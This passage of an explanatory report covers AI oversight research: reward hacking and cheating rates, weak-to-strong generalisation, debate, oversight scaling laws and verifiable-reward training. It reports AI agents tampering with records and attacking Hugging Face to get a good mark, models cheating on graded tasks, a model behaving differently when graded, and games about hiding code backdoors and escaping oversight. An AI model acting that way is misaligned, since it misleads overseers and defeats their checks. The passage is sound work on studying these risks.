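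His main example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI security test attacked the platform Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he says the agents tampered with records and attacked the platform to get a good mark.

Other measurements from 2026 show that such behaviour is common but that its frequency varies widely between models. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them attempted to cheat. The models often admitted it when asked, but more than half the time they didn't acknowledge that it was wrong. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI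 safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest after Claude was Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%.

Many of these shortcuts probably come from training on automatic checks, such as tests of whether a program works, so the figures don't measure how often human raters go wrong. They are still relevant to Christiano's claim, which covers any kind of score.

An Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* partly supports him. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including many that were faulty or impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. But it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and it behaved no worse than the regular model on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. It complied with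 the dangerous requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

Bad grading did produce a model that pursued high scores, but mainly when a score was available. That is narrower than a general desire for high scores, which is somewhat reassuring for a user who asks an everyday question. It is less reassuring for the developer, because it is hard to use grading to assess a model that behaves differently when graded.

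Christiano also forecasts a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. He said the odds would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he hopes for much better because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, according to Infobae, which cites Gizmodo. He describes all such numbers as subjective. They also depend on how capable AI systems become and how governments respond, and experiments on raters can't settle those questions.

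### Better raters, rubrics and reward models

Expert raters should catch mistakes that others miss. Many programmers dislike AI models' habit of adding checks for errors that can't occur when writing code. In *Aligned to whom?* (2026), software engineer Ryan Lopopolo blames this habit on non-expert raters. He gives no data on who rated the code, so this is an informed guess. If he is right, hiring better programmers as raters would fix the habit. But he doubts that expertise solves the problem in general, because a software expert may not be able to judge accounting, and he expects models to find shortcuts in any rubric or automatic grader.

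A rubric can still make a rater's job easier. She might check whether an electricity plan states its fuel-price assumptions and whether supply covers peak demand in each year, instead of giving the plan one overall mark. A confident tone then raises the score less. But a plan can meet every listed criterion and still fail for a reason the list omits, and training will favour such plans if they are easier to produce than sound ones.

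Giving raters more time is not enough by itself either. In the reading experiment, one reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had no time limit, and the model trained with it still raised other people's error rate by more than 15 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the raters made mistakes even with unlimited time or the reward model reproduced their judgments poorly.

Developers can also make the reward model harder to exploit. They can train several reward models and trust a high score only if the models agree, or they can mark down answers whose quality is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, including one whose title says that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can share the same errors, just as raters can.

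Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a better reward helps. They repeated their training with a reward for actual correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So reinforcement learning itself had not made the earlier wrong answers so convincing. But this version required knowing the right answers, and developers usually turn to raters when they don't know them.

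## Whether weaker supervisors can train and check stronger models

A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can still train a model on flawed judgments and hope that it becomes more accurate than those judgments. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model does this after training on a weaker supervisor's labels. The developer can also try to improve the judgments, for example by giving raters a second model that points out mistakes.

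Weak-to-strong generalisation is hard to test with human supervisors, because nobody could mark answers that went beyond human knowledge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model in place of the human rater.

### How much of the gap a student recovers

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, to see roughly the best it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the three results together:

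PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (fully supervised strong model − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. Because the PGR is a share of the gap, it would also be 50% if the three scores were 88%, 89% and 90%.

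All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In the comparisons with the widest gap on language tasks and chess, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Typically about half, but about 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Rewarding confidence raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
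| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer raters prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers added 10 to 20 points |

The poor result on the last task matters most for RLHF, because the reward model is trained to predict raters' preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. However, the "correct answers" in that task were human raters' choices, so the experiment tested whether a large model could recover people's preferences from a small model's guesses, not whether it could judge correctly where the raters were wrong.

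On the language tasks, the big improvement came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted a label. Without this, students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. With unlimited data, plain training should make the student a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of 0. So the student outperforms its supervisor partly because training ends before it has finished learning to imitate. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

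*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the language experiment, including the reward for confidence, with open models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Across 180 training runs, the supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the fully supervised models 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 46%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models, though the supervisors and students were much closer in size than in OpenAI's widest comparisons.

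### What the student already knows

The student's extra accuracy can't come from the labels, so the most likely source is pretraining. For example, a small model might label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable but get the sarcastic ones wrong. A large model may already distinguish praise from sarcasm, because this helps it predict what a reviewer will write next. The labels match that distinction better than anything else the large model has learned, so it learns to apply the distinction and gets the sarcastic reviews right. In this account, the supervisor only has to show the student which parts of its existing knowledge are relevant.

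Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct answers from the large model's internal state, much as other researchers did with the chess model Maia-2. The classifier was right 72% of the time on average. After they trained the large model on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model trained entirely on correct answers. Training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

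Researchers have tried to explain theoretically when a student model outperforms its weaker supervisor, including in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student gets examples right that the supervisor mislabelled. In coverage expansion, it generalizes to kinds of examples that the labels covered poorly.

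An invented example shows how a student can correct errors in its labels. Say the right answers to three questions are 10, 20 and 30, and the supervisor's labels are 13, 17 and 33. The student can only learn straight lines, and the line that best fits the labels by squared error gives 11, 21 and 31. The supervisor's mean squared error is 9 and the student's is 1. The difference of 8 equals the mean squared difference between the student's answers and the labels.

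According to Goel and colleagues, Charikar and colleagues showed in 2024 that how much a student disagrees with its supervisor after training correlates with how much more accurate it is than the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

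Whether a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern it can easily learn. In the example, the right answers lie on a straight line and the supervisor's mistakes zigzag around it, so the student can't copy them. If the labels had been 12, 22 and 32, the student would have learned them perfectly, mistakes included. Similarly, a rater who consistently favours longer answers could teach that preference to a very capable student.

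### Why a small model is a poor stand-in for a person

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may overstate how well human supervision would work. One is that pretraining gives models practice at predicting people's mistakes but not a smaller model's, so a stronger model may copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily.

The other reason is that the pretraining text probably contained questions similar to the test questions, along with people's correct answers. No such text would exist for knowledge that people don't have, so a supervisor might find that knowledge harder to draw out. To test this concern, the researchers had AlexNet, an older image classifier, label images for a student network that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The student became much more accurate than AlexNet, so a supervisor can sometimes draw out an ability that the student never saw anyone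 demonstrate.

The comparison may also be too pessimistic about today's raters. Jan Leike, one of the researchers on the project, said in a 2024 talk that people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) called the case against RLHF an argument by analogy, not a proof, because people differ from small models.

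### Critiques and solutions that are easier to check

Leike's talk also covered OpenAI's attempts to help raters directly. In one project, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them. OpenAI then used RLHF to train a critic model to point out such bugs. A rater who might never find a bug unaided can often confirm it after the critic points to the line.

The critic missed far fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did, but the bugs came from the same source as those in the critic's training data. The harder test measured whether the critic helped people tell correct programs from faulty ones when they couldn't run the code. People did better with the critic on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'".

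In another project, OpenAI used school math problems to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. An honest model tried to solve each problem correctly and convince a small checker model, a "sneaky" model tried to convince the checker of a wrong solution, and the checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People then judged solutions, with at most 45 seconds for each. They became more accurate and faster as the models' training went on, even though the checker was a small model.

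When OpenAI instead trained a model only to get the answer right, people became worse at judging its solutions. Wen and colleagues found the opposite. When they rewarded correct answers, the remaining wrong ones misled people less. The two studies used different tasks and time limits, so it isn't clear which effect is more common. Making solutions easier to check also had a drawback, because the honest model solved fewer problems than OpenAI's researchers thought it could. Leike suggested letting the model work out the answer privately before writing an explanation for the checker, but his team had not tried it.

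### Debate before a judge

A critic can also be wrong, and a rater may not be able to tell. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that lying would be harder than telling the truth when the other model was looking for flaws.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and up to 900 words of argument. A tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges took part in "consultancy", where they questioned a single model assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

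| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the model judges more accurate, while making a lone consultant more persuasive made the judges less accurate. People's confidence was also informative. They were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

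But the judges in this experiment could have understood the story if they had been given it. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% when it relied on debate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without confirmed quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was correct.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage on six of their nine tasks by showing judges and debaters the same material. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On questions in mathematics, science and logic, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than when it answered alone. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

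Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. The comparison with a judge working alone is more informative, and suggests that much of debate's benefit in the earlier experiment came from telling judges what was in the story. However, none of the models had trained for debate, and Kenton and colleagues think training judges for it might produce a clearer advantage.

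### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker model's chance of successful oversight changes as the model it oversees becomes more capable. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same formula as reward-model scores but on a different scale. An overseer rated 400 points below the model trying to evade it succeeds about 9% of the time. Because a model can be better at one game or role than its general ability suggests, the researchers gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and evading in four games, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena.

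"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" assumes that a model's skill at a game stays flat until it is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. Once two players have mastered noughts and crosses, for instance, being more intelligent no longer helps either of them. The outcome of oversight therefore depends on the gap in general ability between the overseer and the model it oversees, and on how steeply each one's skill at its role rises with general ability.

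They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time. The estimates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability and use the best number of steps for each game.

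| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer of two | 51.7% |

Debate's 51.7% amounts to almost no oversight, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds. Debate still has the highest number of the four, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites it as the most successful. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

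The more encouraging result for debate is that more capable judges did better on most question sets, while more capable debaters were hardly any harder to judge. In the backdoor game, evaders gained more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

Engels and colleagues warn that their games are simpler than real oversight. The researchers had to tell the models to misbehave, and errors in a real chain of overseers might compound. In a real debate, the two models might also cooperate to deceive the judge. The percentages are more useful for comparing the games than for predicting how often a company would lose control of a model.

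### Debate with human judges

The most recent trial of debate with human judges had more favourable results than trials with weaker models as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

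Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). Accuracy barely changed among people who questioned a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debates evidently corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Carro and colleagues also claim the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of a real effect. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may have been chance.

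Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend, and the evidence on that is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage, but it didn't clearly grow on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI persuaders benefited less than human ones from arguing for the truth. When people had little confidence in their own view, the AI was as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. An opponent might have exposed some of those falsehoods, but people are most likely to need help with the questions they are unsure about.

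Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge choose an answer. In RLHF, the judge's choices would also train the debaters, which could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues summarise two 2026 experiments that tried this. In one, a weaker judge's rewards made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge. In the other, models trained with debate exploited faulty rewards less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. Debate may therefore make a reward harder to exploit, but not safe to optimise indefinitely.

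### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, because models are cheaper and faster than people. How well this works depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 (5%) wrong. If the checker catches 80% of those errors, 10 remain, or 1% of all the answers. If it shares most of the model's mistakes and catches only 20%, 40 remain, or 4%.

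Checkers also reject correct answers. Say that both of these checkers wrongly reject 10% of them:

| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 40 |
| Correct answers rejected | 95 | 95 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 30% | 10% |
| Total errors if the checker overrules the model | 105 | 135 |

The last row assumes yes-or-no questions, so overruling a correct answer always makes it wrong. Even the better checker would raise the number of errors from 50 to 105. Letting it overrule the model helps only if it rejects fewer than 40 of the 950 correct answers, or about 4%. For the other checker, the limit is 10 correct answers, or about 1%. A developer could send the rejected answers to a person instead, but that person would have to review 135 answers to find the 40 errors the better checker caught.

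The same trade-off appeared when Kenton and colleagues let a model choose which answer to defend. The model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it argued alone, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent led judges to reject many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. On the reading tasks, judges were less accurate overall with the opponent than without.

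A measure of how far two models share mistakes has to allow for the agreement expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extend this measure to account for each model's confidence and whether two wrong answers are the same.

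The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, one Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen scored lower than the Llama on a multiple-choice version of the test, 41% to 51%.

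Students also improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. On questions that the supervisor got right and a fully supervised student got wrong, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42% of the time. They had evidently learned something from their supervisors that they couldn't have worked out from what they already knew.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from different developers and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy. If this continues, a developer who replaces a weak checker with a strong one may get a more capable checker that misses the same errors as the model it checks. The study covers only multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025, and the correlation it found doesn't establish that similarity causes oversight to fail.

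Adding more model judges won't help much if they all get the same questions wrong, as the eleven judges did with the misleading questions. Carro and colleagues tried groups of three to seven model judges that voted or discussed their answers, but no arrangement significantly improved accuracy. Weighted voting among human judges who had read a debate, however, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

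### When people and AI do better together

People may catch mistakes that models share, but adding a person doesn't always improve the result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Pairs tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and gain when creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall gain or loss.

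The table of checkers suggests one reason for this pattern. A person who is less accurate than the AI has to know when to overrule it, and each time they overrule a correct answer, they cancel out a useful correction. Human review may still be useful when the AI is more accurate, because a company may care more about a few dangerous errors than about average accuracy.

An earlier experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, was more encouraging. People who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either the model or they themselves did alone. They might have learned to find the model's mistakes by questioning it.

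Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for some of the gain. On the factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People could have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works when people and the model know different things, but it doesn't require anyone to detect a mistake on a subject they don't understand.

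In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that are difficult without specialist knowledge. They told participants that the model, a version of GPT-4, was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but not overall.

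In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Looking for evidence can therefore strengthen a rater's trust in a mistake, especially if she expects the model to be right. Recchia and colleagues expect that, as models improve, people will have less of an advantage from knowing things that models don't, though this advantage may last longer in areas where AI systems remain weak.

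## Training on results that no rater has to judge

The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can learn from the results of its games without relying on human raters or AI checkers, both of which can approve a wrong answer. Go also allows an unusually clean comparison, because DeepMind built one program that started from human games and another that trained without any.

### Go with and without human games

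The first program, AlphaGo, began with a network that learned to predict the moves of human experts. The network then played against itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. A second network learned from such games to predict the winner from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

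AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started with random moves and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with three steps:

1. A network takes a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to simulate 1,600 continuations. The move probabilities that come out of the search are usually much better than the network's own.
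2. The program plays a whole game against itself, using the search to choose each move.
3. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the penalty that training lowers for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ

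where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, and πₐ and pₐ are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move a. Nothing in the formula depends on a person's opinion.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger version for 40 days and tested it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also learned from human data. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

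Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves only. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences, and later tended to play previously unknown variations.

Master's 60 wins show that learning from human games doesn't keep a program at human level if it goes on to learn from results. Master was weaker than AlphaGo Zero but far stronger than any person. Its wins qualify the explanation in a DeepMind blog post, quoted by Scientific American, that AlphaGo Zero was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

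Go has two advantages that few other tasks share. A program can simulate any move exactly with very little computation. Every game also has a winner, so even a program that plays at random learns something from its first game. A language model that wrote random symbols would practically never produce a correct proof, so it would have no success to learn from.

### Checking answers instead of rating them

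Language models avoid this problem by starting from pretraining, which makes some of their answers sensible. The method that then trains them on checked results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem with a known answer, it works as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions, often eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests.
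3. Training makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The updated model tries more problems, and the cycle repeats.

A common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) decides how strongly to reinforce each solution by comparing it with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

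If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When only one is right, its advantage rises to 2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

People still choose the problems and write the answer keys and tests, but no rater has to understand the model's solution. The keys and tests check only the final result, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

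### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Researchers often treat pass@k at a large k as the limit of what a model can solve. To estimate it, they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one.

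Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, as an invented example with two problems shows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

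Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows results for one 7-billion-parameter model on competition-level mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
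| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts at each of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the trained version of a 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and the original model solved those and four more. The researchers read solutions to the hardest problems to rule out lucky guesses, and found sound reasoning for most of them. They concluded that RLVR makes a model produce correct solutions more often but doesn't enable it to solve problems the original couldn't. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one did enable it to solve more problems than the original could.

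Their data contain a small exception. One of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared, Reinforce++, finished ahead of the original model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems. The lead was never more than 0.6 points, so it may be chance.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the method works differently in Go because there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves. In their explanation, a language model relies on pretraining to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from what it learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and earn 0, which pushes the model back towards familiar solutions.

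By contrast, *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling (as summarised in Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026).

A model could outdo its raters whichever side is right, because the limit Yue and colleagues propose depends on the original model's abilities rather than the raters'. Suppose the original model finds a certain proof once in 1,000 attempts and no rater could find it at all. Training the model to find that proof reliably would then be enough for it to outdo the raters.

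### Problems that the original model did not solve

Abdulsalam and colleagues looked for new abilities by training a small model from scratch on a symbol-replacement game in which they could check every step. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a", so the string "bae" shrinks to "a" in two steps. The model had to shrink a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time exceeded that limit.

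The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final symbol, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", that never appeared in its pretraining data.

The researchers then tried the idea on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, by having it simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. After this training, it rarely solved the problems whose full solutions were too long, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts, at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

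This is good evidence that training on checked results can teach a model procedures it had almost never used before. But the original models already knew every step and failed because they ran out of space. The experiments therefore show that training can combine known steps into something new, but not that it can supply a missing step. Practice in pretraining also mattered, as models that had seldom seen several reductions in a row never reliably developed shortcuts.

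Training on failures also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to imitate only its own successful solutions, it improved quickly and then stalled. A successful solution can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and the model learns to copy that step too. GRPO makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failed solutions than in successful ones.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@256 can fall while a model is learning to solve new problems. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's chance of solving it on each attempt is roughly 1/8, and its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and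 twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During this training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, by making the failed solutions less likely. These problems would have had no effect on training under GRPO's usual formula. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests.

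A model may therefore have learned something new even if its average falls. But the original model may already have had the ability, even if it failed 256 times. If it had a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem, it would still fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The gains were also uneven. The full method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 competition, but that is only three more problems out of 30. On three other tests, the change was 0.4 points or less.

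### When more reliable steps become a new ability

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, and has about a 1.5% chance of completing it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 7.7% of attempts and has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. It can now complete a proof that was out of reach in practice, even though it could already do each step.

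Training on checked results also seems to do more than make a model favour the answers it was already most likely to give. *Reasoning with Sampling* found that favouring those answers could match reinforcement learning, but Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two approaches on mathematics in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The gains from favouring likely answers were limited, and were smaller and less stable than those from rewarding correct answers.

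The training recipe can determine whether a model gains new skills or mostly improves the ones it has. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models mastered families of problems on which the original model always failed. Their training gave partial credit at first and later gave credit only for full solutions. With easier problems or weaker recipes, training mostly improved existing skills.

Some papers still argue that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its own experiment "decisive" evidence for this, but the test had 30 problems, and the fall in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3% amounts to one problem. Studies of models' internal states also disagree with each other. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representation of errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting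 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appeared only later in training.

Work from 2026 weakens the claim that RLVR can never add ability, because Abdulsalam and colleagues found a clear counterexample under controlled conditions. It also supports the more modest finding of Yue and colleagues that ordinary training mainly improves reliability and can make a model lose rare solutions. Neither result shows how often training adds abilities in the largest commercial models, because the experiments used much smaller ones.

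### Mathematics beyond the answer key

The largest models now produce mathematics that few people could. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model scored about 5% when the collection launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can go beyond human knowledge.

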